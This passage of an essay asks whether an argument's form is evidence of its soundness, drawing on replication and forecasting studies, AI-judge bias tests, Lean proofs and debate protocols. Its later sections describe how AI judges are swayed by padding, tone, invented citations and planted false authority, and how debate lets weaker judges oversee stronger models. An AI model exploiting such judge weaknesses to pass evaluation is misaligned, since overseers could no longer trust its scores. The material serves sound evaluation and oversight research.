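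Schoenfield solves this by changing what the doubt is about. She separates the opinion a person would give within a few seconds from the one they would reach after unlimited reflection. People normally defer to their reflective opinion as they would to an expert. When the pilot learns about the hypoxia, she stops deferring, because conclusions she reaches in that condition aren't reliable evidence about the fuel. Her doubt is then about her own psychology and its reliability, which are ordinary matters of fact. Schoenfield means this to describe what she herself does when she gives up a belief in such cases, not to be a theory of ideal reasoners.

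### A 1% chance of malfunction

Now suppose that a perfect checker examines an argument that had a 50% chance of being sound, and finds that it is sound. The checker has never made a mistake, but it allows a 1% chance that it has malfunctioned this time, which would make its verdict random. The probability of a correct verdict is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995

so the argument is 99.5% likely to be sound, or 199 to 1. If it also has a feature with a form ratio of 3, and malfunctions are equally likely with or without that feature, the odds become

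199 × 3 = 597

which is a probability of about 99.8%. The chance that the argument is unsound falls from one in 200 to about one in 600. This is the same proportional reduction that form gives a reader who has made a partial check.

Skipper's view permits this step. Christensen's does too, but it holds that the checker's remaining uncertainty about logic falls short of one ideal. Smithies forbids it for an ideal reasoner if the only question is whether the argument's steps follow, because she should already be certain of the answer, but he would permit it for everyone else. Titelbaum's thesis forbids it only if rationality requires certainty about logic. Weatherson would probably forbid it for very simple inferences, since he thinks a conclusion can stay justified despite a weak doubt about a basic inference. He accepts that such doubts usually count for more complicated inferences.

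Schoenfield's argument allows the calculation because the 1% is a doubt about whether the verdict is true, not about what it is rational to believe. But the calculation starts at 50% on what may be a question of logic, so it describes a reasoner who hasn't finished thinking rather than a perfect Bayesian. It also treats the verdict as a summary of the content, much as Weatherson's principle does.

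Weatherson's regress also threatens this calculation. If the checker allowed a 1% chance of malfunction when assessing the verdict, another 1% when assessing that assessment, and so on, its confidence would fall to 68% after 100 rounds and keep falling towards 50%. The calculation avoids this by using a single 1% chance to cover every possible error, including errors in the arithmetic. That is a reasonable way to describe a drug or a hardware fault, but it stops the regress by assumption.

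An ideal reasoner can still be unsure of premises about the world. Even Smithies requires her to be omniscient only about logic, so she may follow every step of the corrosion model without knowing whether someone copied the soil measurements correctly. Suppose she is certain that the steps follow but only 90% sure of the premises. If a sign of care is three times as common when such premises are true as when one is false, it should raise her probability that the argument is sound from 90% to 96%. Form is therefore useful to her on all of these views, and more useful than it is in the malfunction case.

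Raising confidence from 99.5% to 99.8% will rarely change anyone's decision. It matters only if the harm from accepting an unsound argument would be between 199 and 597 times the benefit of accepting a sound one. A second check would usually help more. If malfunctions occur independently in each run, the chance that an argument is unsound after two favourable verdicts is about one in 40,000. If a fault affects both runs in the same way, the second verdict adds no information, but form could still help.

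Form matters more when a reasoner has larger doubts about their own reliability. Suppose Jocko's drug makes verdicts random for everyone except the 1% who are immune, and a logician who has drunk the coffee examines an argument with even odds of being sound. A favourable verdict raises the probability only to 50.5%, but a feature of form with a likelihood ratio of 3 then raises it to 75%. On Christensen's and Skipper's views, these figures apply even if the logician is immune and has checked the argument perfectly.

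## Does form track soundness? Texts whose claims were later tested

A form ratio of 3 would help even a very reliable checker, but 3 was an invented number. To measure a real ratio, researchers compare texts whose claims held up when other people later tested them with texts whose claims didn't. They have done this for published experiments that other laboratories repeated and for forecasts whose outcomes are now known. Form is informative in both, but the ratios are mostly below 2, and readers aren't good at guessing which features matter.

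### Experiments that other laboratories repeated

Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024), in *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, collected 299 studies from psychology and behavioural economics that other researchers had tried to replicate by running them again on new participants. In most cases a replication counted as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. The replicators judged 42% of the attempts successful.

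Herzenstein and colleagues then trained statistical models to predict which studies had replicated. One model used only metadata, such as the sample size, effect size, p-value, keywords, citations and facts about the authors. Others used only the authors' description of the study, which the researchers turned into numbers in two ways, with *word embeddings* and with measures of style. Word embeddings give similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts, so they reflect topic as well as style. The style measures were counts of words from dictionaries (quantifiers, future-tense verbs, positive emotions and so on), a readability score and a measure of how closely the text followed the structure of a story.

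They measured each model by its *area under the curve*, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen study that replicated than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing gives .5, and a perfect model gets 1.

| What the model used | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Metadata | .696 |
| Text of the study, as word embeddings | .703 |
| Text of the study, as style measures | .683 |
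| Metadata and both kinds of text measure | .725 |

The text alone did about as well as the metadata, even though the metadata included the p-value and the sample size. The researchers got these averages by training each model on a random 80% of the studies and testing it on the rest, 10,000 times. Adding the text to the metadata improved the predictions in about 70% of these splits. All the splits reuse the same 299 studies, so they are weaker evidence than 10,000 separate tests would be. But the text also helped when the researchers trained on articles published before 2012 and tested on 63 studies from later articles, where it raised the area from .673 to .820.

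Abstracts were much less informative. Their style measures alone scored only .57, and adding the abstract's text to the metadata did not improve the score. Herzenstein and colleagues point out that many journals prescribe how to write an abstract, which would leave the abstracts of good and bad studies little room to differ.

The studies that replicated tended to have longer sentences and more numbers, quantifiers ("more", "each"), prepositions, present-tense verbs and words expressing certainty ("all", "total"). Those that failed to replicate were more abstract and contained more future-tense verbs, more uses of "we" and "they" and more positive words ("strong", "important"). They also more often built up a tension and then resolved it, as stories do. Herzenstein and colleagues suggest that authors have a hunch about how solid a result is, and that they describe it in detail when they trust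 it but try harder to persuade when they don't, perhaps without knowing it.

The evidence for any single feature is weak. Of the 16 markers of replicable studies, only quantifiers, prepositions and certainty words were statistically significant when the researchers tested them one at a time with the metadata held constant. Certainty words marked studies that replicated and positive-emotion words marked studies that failed, but "positive" is among the most common words in both dictionaries. In a psychology paper it often only describes the direction of a correlation. The hunch theory has somewhat better support from six articles that each contained one study that replicated and another that didn't. Of the 26 style measures that differed noticeably between such pairs, 20 differed in the same direction as in the full sample. Both studies in a pair had the same authors and general topic, so these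 can't explain the difference, but six articles are too few for a statistical test.

### Turning the result into a form ratio

An area under the curve isn't a form ratio, but a simple model can convert one into the other. Suppose that the scores of the two groups of studies follow bell curves of equal width, and count a study as having good form if its score is above the midpoint between the two averages. An area of .70 then means that 64% of the replicable studies have good form and 36% of the others do, which is a ratio of about 1.8. Starting from the 42% of studies that replicated,

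42/58 × 1.8 = 1.3

which is a probability of about 57%. If the study's form is bad, the probability falls to about 28.5%. These figures only illustrate the size of the effect, since the real scores may not follow such tidy curves. The style measures alone, with their area of .683, would give a ratio of about 1.7.

A ratio of 1.8 is as strong as the evidence from passing a content check that catches 44% of flaws. Few people reading outside their own field could be sure of catching more. Very high scores would be stronger evidence. In the same model, a study two standard deviations above the midpoint has a ratio of 4.4, but fewer than 3% of studies score that high.

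Readers who have already seen the p-value and the sample size should give form less weight. If the text raises the area from .696 to .725, then under the same model it adds a ratio of only about 1.4 to the evidence from the metadata, which would move an even chance to 59%. The sample is also small, so an area of .70 could easily be .64 or .76, and the ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.2.

The model also combines dozens of measures, and readers don't count things like prepositions. Herzenstein and colleagues looked for signs that people pick up the same information, using 99 studies whose replications experts had bet on in advance. The model's predictions correlated more strongly with the betting prices when it used the text (.61 instead of .51). But they had trained the model on the outcomes of all 299 studies, including these 99. Adding measures can help a model fit the outcomes it was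 trained on, and the experts were trying to predict those same outcomes, so the stronger correlation doesn't show that the experts were responding to style.

### Forecasts and the reasons people gave for them

Forecasting tournaments provide many more texts. Participants give the probability of an event, such as a North Korean missile launch before a certain date, and may write a short justification. The organisers later score each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% for an event that happened scores 0.04, and lower scores are better.

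*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) studied 55,099 forecast justifications by 2,284 people on the website Good Judgment Open. After adjusting accuracy scores for the difficulty of the questions, it compared the 500 most accurate forecasters with the 500 least accurate. The best forecasters wrote longer justifications, used less emotional language, hedged more, quoted outside sources more often, used more numbers and referred more to the past.

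One of these comparisons gives a form ratio directly. On average, 18.5% of a top forecaster's justifications were at least 100 words long (counting punctuation marks as words), compared with 8.3% of a bottom forecaster's, a ratio of 2.2. A reader who thought a writer equally likely to belong to either group should raise the probability of the top group to 69% after seeing a long justification, but lower it only to 47% after a short one, because nearly everyone usually writes short ones. The comparison leaves out the 1,284 forecasters in the middle, which makes length look more useful than it would be for judging a forecaster chosen at random.

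Computer models that could use any word, including words about the topic, could tell top forecasters from bottom ones about 70% of the time, and about 65% of the time when the groups grew to 1,000 each. A model that had only measures of hedging, quotation and attention to the past or future was right 61% of the time. If a model makes both kinds of mistake equally often, 65% accuracy gives a likelihood ratio of 1.9, and 61% gives about 1.6.

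In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues tested two more specific features. The first is the use of *comparison classes*, or asking how often things of this kind happen. When asked about a missile launch, one forecaster used a comparison class by noting that the last such launch had been in 2017, while another speculated that Kim Jong Un wanted attention. The second feature, *dialectical complexity*, is the extent to which a writer deals with conflicting considerations. Writers who do this use more "howevers", while those who pile up reasons on one side use more "moreovers". A reader can notice both features without knowing whether the forecast is any good.

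Karvetski and colleagues scored justifications by computer and compared each forecaster's average with their accuracy:

| Feature | 485 paid online workers, 2019 | Good Judgment Project, 2010–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | .18 | .32 |
| Dialectical complexity | .20 | .28 |
| Tentative words | .17 | .03 |

The figures are correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. If both quantities follow bell curves, a correlation of .20 means a forecaster above average on the feature has a 56% chance of being above average in accuracy, a form ratio of 1.3. A correlation of .32 gives 60% and a ratio of 1.5. Comparison classes and dialectical complexity both predicted accuracy significantly better than the length of the justification did.

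In the second tournament, the organisers also randomly assigned some forecasters to be judged by how well their justifications followed guidelines, the first of which was to use comparison classes. These forecasters wrote about 21 more words per justification. Being judged this way increased their use of comparison classes about as much as working in a team did, but it raised their accuracy by only 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for working in a team. So using comparison classes is probably weaker evidence of a forecaster's accuracy when the forecaster has been told to include them.

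### What readers liked and what helped them

These studies used computers to find the informative features. The most discouraging evidence on whether people can find them comes from Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting*. They took comments that forecasters had written to explain their predictions and showed them as anonymous tips to forecasters in a parallel tournament. For 8,498 comments, they recorded how useful people rated them and how often readers changed a forecast after reading them. For the 4,317 comments that had led to at least one change, they also recorded whether the new forecasts were better than the old ones.

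People were more likely to change their forecasts after reading highly rated comments (a correlation of .45), but the ratings had almost no relation to whether the changes improved the forecasts (.01). Longer comments tended to get higher ratings (.59), but length had almost no relation to improvement (.02). Readers also gave higher ratings to comments with numbers, parentheses, quotations and references to news articles. The comments that improved forecasts contained more adverbs, more conjunctions such as "though" and "whereas", and more negative words such as "no" and "unlikely".

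Some of the gap is due to noise. Many comments led to only one change, and a single forecast can improve by luck, so even a perfect judge's ratings would have correlated weakly with improvement. But when Schwartz and colleagues tested their own model on 500 comments with more than three changes each, its predictions had a correlation of .21 with improvement, while length still had a correlation of only .02. The text contained useful information that people's ratings seem to have missed.

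This supports both the sceptics' view that readers can't trust their own sense of a good argument and the defenders' reply that some features are informative even when the overall impression isn't. Length may still be evidence about the writer, since better forecasters wrote more in the data from Good Judgment Open. But a long comment from a better forecaster may still contain nothing that a reader can use.

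### Whether the same features work in both fields

Zong and colleagues also examined about 16,000 notes in which 19 financial analysts predicted companies' earnings per share. Here they compared each analyst's more accurate forecasts with the same analyst's less accurate ones. A computer could tell these apart from the text about 60% of the time, a ratio of 1.5, and did worse when it had only the style measures. Together with the other studies, this gives three settings in which to compare features:

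| Feature | Studies that replicated | Better geopolitical forecasters | More accurate earnings forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | More | More | More |
| References to the future | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| Hedging | Less | More, in two of three data sets | Less |
| Emotional words | Fewer positive words | Weaker emotion of any kind | Fewer negative words, more positive ones |

Numbers and references to the future are related to accuracy in the same direction throughout, but hedging is not. This matters because those who defend form as evidence like to cite the open marking of weak points. Zong and colleagues suggest that people who hedge more are better forecasters in general, but that any one person is more likely to be right when they hedge less. Among the 19 analysts, those who hedged more did tend to make smaller errors, but the correlation was weak (−.24) and the sample was very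 small.

If they are right, a reader should compare an author's hedging with that author's usual habits. An official who has read ten earlier reports by the author of the water-pipe document can learn something from an unusually hesitant chapter on corrosion. Without that history, the official can't tell whether the hesitancy reflects a careful engineer or a doubtful model.

Detail and attention to opposing considerations may be safer guides than hedging, but the evidence for them is uneven across the two fields. Contrast words, such as "but" and "than", were slightly more common in the studies that replicated, but made almost no difference on their own. Nobody seems to have measured comparison classes or dialectical complexity in replicated experiments.

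### Topic posing as style

A model can appear to have learned style when it has really learned subject matter. Suppose two fields have 100 papers each. In the first, 60 papers are replicable and 80% of its papers are written in a detailed style. In the second, 20 are replicable and 20% are detailed. Suppose also that within each field, detail is equally common among replicable papers and the rest, so the ratio of the two rates is 1. Style then doesn't help predict whether a paper is replicable once its field is known. But when the fields are combined, 65% of the replicable papers are detailed, compared with 40% of the others, a ratio of 1.6.

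Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, trained a model on the text of 388 papers that other researchers had tried to replicate, and used it to estimate the replicability of more than 14,000 others. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found 37 duplicates among the 388, and three papers that appeared with contradictory outcomes. Duplicates can make a model look better than it is, because it may be tested on a paper that was also in its training data. When Mottelson and Kontogiorgos rebuilt the model, they got an area under the curve of .68, compared with .74 in the original. This rose to .76 after they removed the bad entries and tuned the model, so the duplicates weren't responsible for the model's success.

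Their more serious objection is that the model's scores correlated with features they regard as irrelevant to replicability, such as the number of nouns. Of 220 measures of language, 75 were related to the scores, though only five remained so after a correction for the number of tests. Defenders of form can accept this, because a feature can be evidence of replicability without causing it. But Mottelson and Kontogiorgos add that journals and subfields have their own styles, so a model trained on papers from all of them may be scoring papers by subfield. AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* goes further and argues that models that predict social outcomes often have flaws that are impossible to fix.

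Herzenstein and colleagues took more precautions. They kept studies from the same article together, so that a model was never trained on one and tested on another. They also controlled for discipline and keywords when they looked for the features of each group. Topic probably still affected the results. Their style measures include words about leisure ("music", "games"), which were associated with studies that replicated, and words about anxiety, which were associated with studies that didn't. These differences are hard to attribute to how carefully people write.

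Predictions can also reach this level of accuracy without using a paper's text. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) used statistical models to predict the results of four large replication projects and got an area under the curve of .77. In a preregistered test on a new set of replications, they got .73.

### Newer tests

The largest recent effort is SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military research agency. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reported that 49% of 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences replicated. People who assessed claims in structured groups or traded on prediction markets were right 76% to 78% of the time. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reported that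 three automated systems couldn't tell claims that would replicate from claims that wouldn't, but their builders had designed them to predict human experts' judgments rather than replication results.

The Center for Open Science then ran a three-round public competition, which had better results. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), the preprint on the first two rounds, reports that teams received each claim's text, along with its effect size and p-value where available, so the competition didn't test form alone. In the first round, teams could train on hundreds of outcomes from earlier replication projects and had to predict 132 outcomes from SCORE. None of the ten teams did better than someone who gave every claim a 50% chance of replicating, and the median area under the curve was .53. In the second round, after the teams had seen those 132 outcomes, the median rose to .66.

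In the first round, the teams could predict almost nothing about a broader set of social science from patterns in earlier projects, even with p-values to help. Many of Herzenstein and colleagues' 299 studies came from the same sort of projects, so a form ratio measured on psychology experiments may not apply to economics, let alone to engineering reports. The teams may also have built poor models, since the improvement in the second round could reflect new entrants and better methods as well as better data.

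The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* shows that all 15 teams in the second round beat the 50% guess. About 78% of the second-round claims that their best models placed in the top fifth replicated, compared with 55% of claims overall, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. A place in the top fifth therefore had a ratio of 2.9. In the third round, which used only 41 claims from studies of health behaviour, the rates were 61% and 46%, which gives a ratio of 1.8, and just 8 of the 15 teams beat the 50% guess. So models that could use statistics and content as well as wording had ratios not much larger than the one calculated for wording alone. All these tests used papers and forecasts that people wrote mostly before language models became common, and the ratios may since have changed.

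### Replication and accuracy as stand-ins for soundness

A successful replication shows that an effect appeared again, but the original argument may still have been unsound. Whether the effect appeared again also depends on the method of judging success. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, applied thirteen methods to the SCORE replications, and the share that succeeded ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Buzbas and Devezer (2026), in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, object that the usual yes-or-no verdicts assume an exact repetition of the first experiment, which researchers can rarely achieve. A replication may therefore fail because something about the participants or the materials changed.

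If such errors are unrelated to how the original authors wrote, they make form look less informative than it is. Suppose half of all studies are sound, and a feature appears in 60% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones, a ratio of 2. Suppose also that 80% of sound studies replicate and 15% of unsound ones do. The feature will then appear in 55% of the studies that replicate and 36% of those that don't, so researchers would measure a ratio of about 1.5. The real ratio for soundness could therefore be higher than the 1.8 calculated from Herzenstein and colleagues' result.

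The errors could also be related to form, which might make the measured ratio too high. A large, obvious effect is easy to describe in confident detail and easy to reproduce, even if the researchers misunderstood its cause. Their paper would do well on both style and replication, although its main argument was wrong. Forecasts raise a similar problem, because a person can predict an election correctly for bad reasons. Averaging over many questions removes most of the luck, but it still measures how often the forecaster's conclusions are right, not whether their written reasons support them.

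## Do stronger AI evaluators need form less?

The more flaws readers can catch by checking an argument themselves, the less its form can add as evidence. As AI models get better at reasoning, they should catch more flaws, and form should matter less to them. Researchers have tested whether stronger AI judges react less to form, but they know much less about whether these judges improve faster than the arguments they check get harder.

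### Padding, tone and citations

In a typical test, an AI judge says which of two answers to a question is better. It then compares them again after researchers have changed something that shouldn't matter. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran such tests on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. They counted the verdicts that changed and subtracted the number that changed when they simply sent the same question again. These are the remaining changes per 100 verdicts:

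| What the researchers changed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped the order of the answers | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Padded the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Padded the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Added an invented citation to the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Added an invented citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
| Gave either answer an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |

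The order of two answers is no evidence of their quality, so the first row shows a clear improvement. The other rows show a reversed preference. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose an answer more often when it had padding or a citation, while the 2026 judges chose it less often. Padding therefore no longer helps a bad answer, but it hurts a good one, even though every judge had instructions to ignore length.

Some of this distrust may be good judgement. Lukassen and colleagues had a language model make up the citations, one of which credited Nelson Mandela with an interview remark about the last step of a bird's growth. Noticing that such a citation is probably false is part of checking content. The researchers accept that only a test with real citations could show whether the judges are wrong to distrust them.

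Judges reacted most strongly to tone. A language model rewrote correct solutions to maths and science problems to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. When the better solution was rewritten this way, the 2026 judges chose it 55 to 77 percentage points less often. Accurate forecasters do tend to use less emotional language, but a judge that can do calculations such as 40% of $100 shouldn't need tone as evidence that a solution is correct.

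But the test can't show that the judges used form as a clue to correctness. In the tone and padding tests, both answers reached the correct result, and one was just clearer. A judge that had checked both and found them correct could choose only by presentation, so it could react strongly to tone and still have a very high detection rate. The rewriting may also have made the solutions less clear.

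One of the tests comes closer to measuring detection. The researchers had a language model turn the better answer's reasoning into nonsense while keeping the final result, so that a good judge should now prefer the other answer. After correcting for chance, GPT-3.5 Turbo overlooked 35 of 100 flaws, GPT-4o overlooked 1, and the 2026 judges overlooked between 2 and 10. This suggests that d is high for all the later models, but the flaws were absurd, such as using unicorn horns to find the price of a magazine. The 2026 results are also a low estimate of what those models can do, because their step-by-step reasoning was switched off or set low.

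### Judges that reason before they answer

To find out whether a judge uses form in place of checking, researchers have to attach the attractive feature to a wrong answer. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, gave models multiple-choice questions with ten options, and then added a statement that credited a wrong option to some authority. They compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same family that writes out long reasoning before it answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with the false authority:

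| Subject | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 60 → 33 | 94 → 91 |
| Chemistry | 51 → 20 | 91 → 78 |
| History | 67 → 49 | 69 → 52 |
| Psychology | 78 → 66 | 82 → 70 |

In maths, where R1 could work out nearly all the answers, the authority cue lowered its score by only 3 points. In history, R1's score fell about as much as V3's. Long reasoning barely improved R1's accuracy there, presumably because nobody can deduce what happened from first principles. This roughly matches the formula for combining a check with form, which gives an outside clue more influence on a reader who can't check. The exact figures are less reliable than the pattern, since R1's history score without any added cue varied from 69% to 82% between the study's tests.

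Writing out reasoning didn't always help. The false authority cut a smaller reasoning model's score in history from 61% to 29%, while the score of Llama 3.3, the model it was made from, fell only from 69% to 52%.

Reasoning models may even have a bias of their own. Wang and colleagues put the words "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two answers, and the DeepSeek models became more likely to prefer the later one. The researchers suspect that the models learned this from training texts in which a writer thinks for a while and then gives a better answer. If so, the phrase signalled a better answer in those texts, and the models kept treating it as evidence where it wasn't. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes this reaction in its benchmark of judges' biases, along with the preferences for length and for citations.

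The cleanest comparison switches reasoning on and off in the same model. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this with a small model, Qwen3 4B, in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, and had another model pad the wrong answers. Turning reasoning on raised the judge's score for sticking to its verdicts from 74 to 83 out of 100. The score was higher on problems that require reasoning (95) than on difficult comparisons of chat answers (72), which fits the difference between maths and history. But reasoning hardly helped the smallest model in the study with the chat answers. It picked the better one 47% of the time, which is worse than chance.

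Larger and more accurate judges also react less to form. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested eight judges on 419 pairs of answers chosen to be tricky. Padding affected 55% of the weakest judge's verdicts and about 13% of the verdicts of some stronger judges. Swapping the answers changed 32% of the weakest judge's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the stronger judges' verdicts. The biggest differences were between models from different developers, so size alone doesn't explain them. Within one family, a model about 19 times as large as another judged 68% of the tricky pairs correctly, compared with 46% for the smaller model, but did no better on a set of ordinary pairs.

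There is less evidence about confident wording. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) shows how to test it with a pair of answers. One says nothing in particular happens to hair and fingernails after death, and the other calls it "an indisputable fact" that they grow. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues in which AI judges marked answers down for expressing uncertainty. Penalizing uncertainty is probably a mistake in some fields, since the best geopolitical forecasters hedged more than the worst in most of the available data.

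*Grounded but Not Immune* also describes a judge that completed a check and then ignored the result. The judge had to decide whether an AI agent had moved a database correctly, and it inspected the database and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. But the researchers had added a false assessment from a supposed expert, and the judge deferred to it, scoring the work 0.70 and failing it. Without the false assessment, the score was 0.99. Better tools had raised the judge's detection rate to nearly 1 on this task, so the expert's opinion should have counted for almost nothing. A judge can keep relying on form even when a higher detection rate has made it less useful.

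### What a proof checker settles

Formal proof comes closest to a complete check. A program such as Lean checks every step, and tone, length and famous names don't affect the result. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents formal proof as a remedy for a "trust bottleneck" that arises because nobody can personally verify all the mathematics they rely on.

Lean can still have bugs. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a recent soundness bug, a fault that could let a false statement pass. The risk is small because the kernel, the part of Lean that has to be right, is small. People can also export a proof and check it with separate software, as Lean's chief architect points out (de Moura 2026, in *Lean*).

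A bigger gap is between the statement that Lean has checked and the one a reader cares about. Xena illustrates this with two lines of code named "FermatsLastTheorem". They state that for natural numbers a, b, c and any n of at least 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and Lean would not accept a proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. If the code excluded zero and said n = 4 instead of n ≥ 3, Lean would accept a proof, but only of a case that Fermat himself had settled. The theorem would have the same name in either case, so even here a reader who relies on appearances can be misled.

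Reading the statement is usually easy for an expert, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The mathematician who writes the Xena blog hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and thinks the proof itself is the best evidence that the statement is right. That makes sense if most mistakes in the definitions would have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

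In a large-scale example of this, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), it withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did.

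The withdrawals are weak evidence that Lean was responsible for this. They all go back to one error, and 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so a single error placed at random would have landed among them more often than not. The better reason to trust the manuscripts with code is that Lean would not have compiled the code if a sign error had broken a step.

Of the 290 theorems with code, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. So for about 13% of these results, a reader who sees Lean code and concludes that a computer has checked the main theorem would be wrong. The rest of the argument is probably fine, but readers have to check it themselves or rely on other signs.

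Someone also has to run the code. Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. People without such a machine have to rely on someone else's report of the result.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to put mathematics into formal languages, but warn that rushing it would probably do lasting damage. Unchecked definitions are an obvious danger, because every later statement that uses them could mean something other than what it seems to.

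Mathematics is also unusual because its premises are axioms and earlier theorems, which a computer can look up. Lean could confirm that the water-pipe document's conclusion follows from its soil measurements, but not that the measurements are right.

### Formats that make flaws easier to find

An evaluator can demand a format, such as Lean. Once everyone has to use the format, using it no longer distinguishes careful authors from careless ones, so its form ratio falls to 1. The format can still be useful if it makes flaws easier to find.

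In the earlier example, numbered steps and defined terms raised the reader's detection rate from 0.4 to 0.8, and 50 of 100 unsound arguments passed when authors could choose whether to use this format. If the city requires the format and it works equally well for everyone, the detection rate is 0.8 and only 20 pass. When the format was optional, a reader who rejected every argument without it would have let only 5 unsound ones through, but would also have rejected 25 of the 100 sound ones.

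The extreme case is a *probabilistically checkable proof*. Someone who reads a few random lines of a long proof will usually miss a single bad line. In the early 1990s, Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and several other computer scientists proved that any formal proof can be rewritten in a form where reading a few random bits is enough to check it.

A simpler problem shows how this is possible. Two strings of 1,000 bits differ in one place. Comparing ten random positions will reveal the difference only 1% of the time. Now suppose that each string comes with a table that covers every possible set of positions and records whether the number of 1s in that set is odd or even. The entries differ for every set that includes the position where the strings differ, and half of all sets include it. Ten random entries will therefore reveal the difference with probability

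1 − (1/2)¹⁰ = 99.9%

One small difference changes half of the table's entries. But with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, the table would be too long to write out, and someone could fill it in dishonestly. The real construction uses much shorter encodings and random tests that catch dishonest ones.

In this format, the rewritten proof is longer than the original but still manageable. The checker reads the statement and a fixed number of bits of the proof, however long the proof is. It always accepts a correct proof. If the statement has no proof of the claimed length, the checker rejects whatever the writer submits at least half the time. After twenty independent rounds, a false claim gets through less than once in a million times, so a form ratio of 3 hardly matters.

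This guarantee holds however clever the writer is, because the checker chooses which bits to read after the writer has finished. Cryptographers use related methods to let a small computer check a long calculation done by a large one. But the method has the same limits as Lean. The argument has to be formal already, and the statement has to mean what the reader thinks it means.

### Debate before a weaker judge

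Debate is an attempt to do something similar for arguments in ordinary language. Two AI systems defend opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, one of them wrong, and the judge has time to check only one. A step chosen at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the wrong one. In a debate, the opponent can say which half of the argument contains the flaw, then which half of that half, and so on, until after ten rounds only one step is left for the judge to check.

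The detection rate now depends on the opponent as well as the judge. If the opponent finds 80% of flaws and the judge recognises 90% of the ones it points out, the rate is

0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

The scheme fails if the opponent can't find the flaw, perhaps because the argument is too tangled. It also does harm if the opponent can persuade the judge to reject a sound step.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. A document with a single author is closer to consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the judges' mistakes with human consultants happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

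Those comparisons may overstate debate's advantage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that a consultant who must defend an answer it doesn't believe may be worse than one who can choose which answer to defend. Many of the experiments also hid a passage of text from the judge, so debaters could win by quoting it. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller in maths, coding and logic, where no text was hidden. The paper tested debate on subjects where the researchers could verify the answers, and found that it does help a weaker judge tell which ones are correct.

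*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for AI judges. It used questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries that require specialist knowledge. In five experiments with 507 people, debate made the human judges more accurate. Hearing a single expert did not, with accuracy at 51% before the expert's argument and 49% after it. In more than 40 experiments with weaker language models as judges, debate sometimes raised accuracy, sometimes lowered it and sometimes made no difference.

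These findings may be compatible, because debate raises the detection rate only if it leads to something the judge can check. In maths or coding, a debater can direct a weak judge to one line the judge can check. In a dispute about a recent discovery, the decisive point may itself take expertise to assess, so the judge is left comparing how well the two sides argue.

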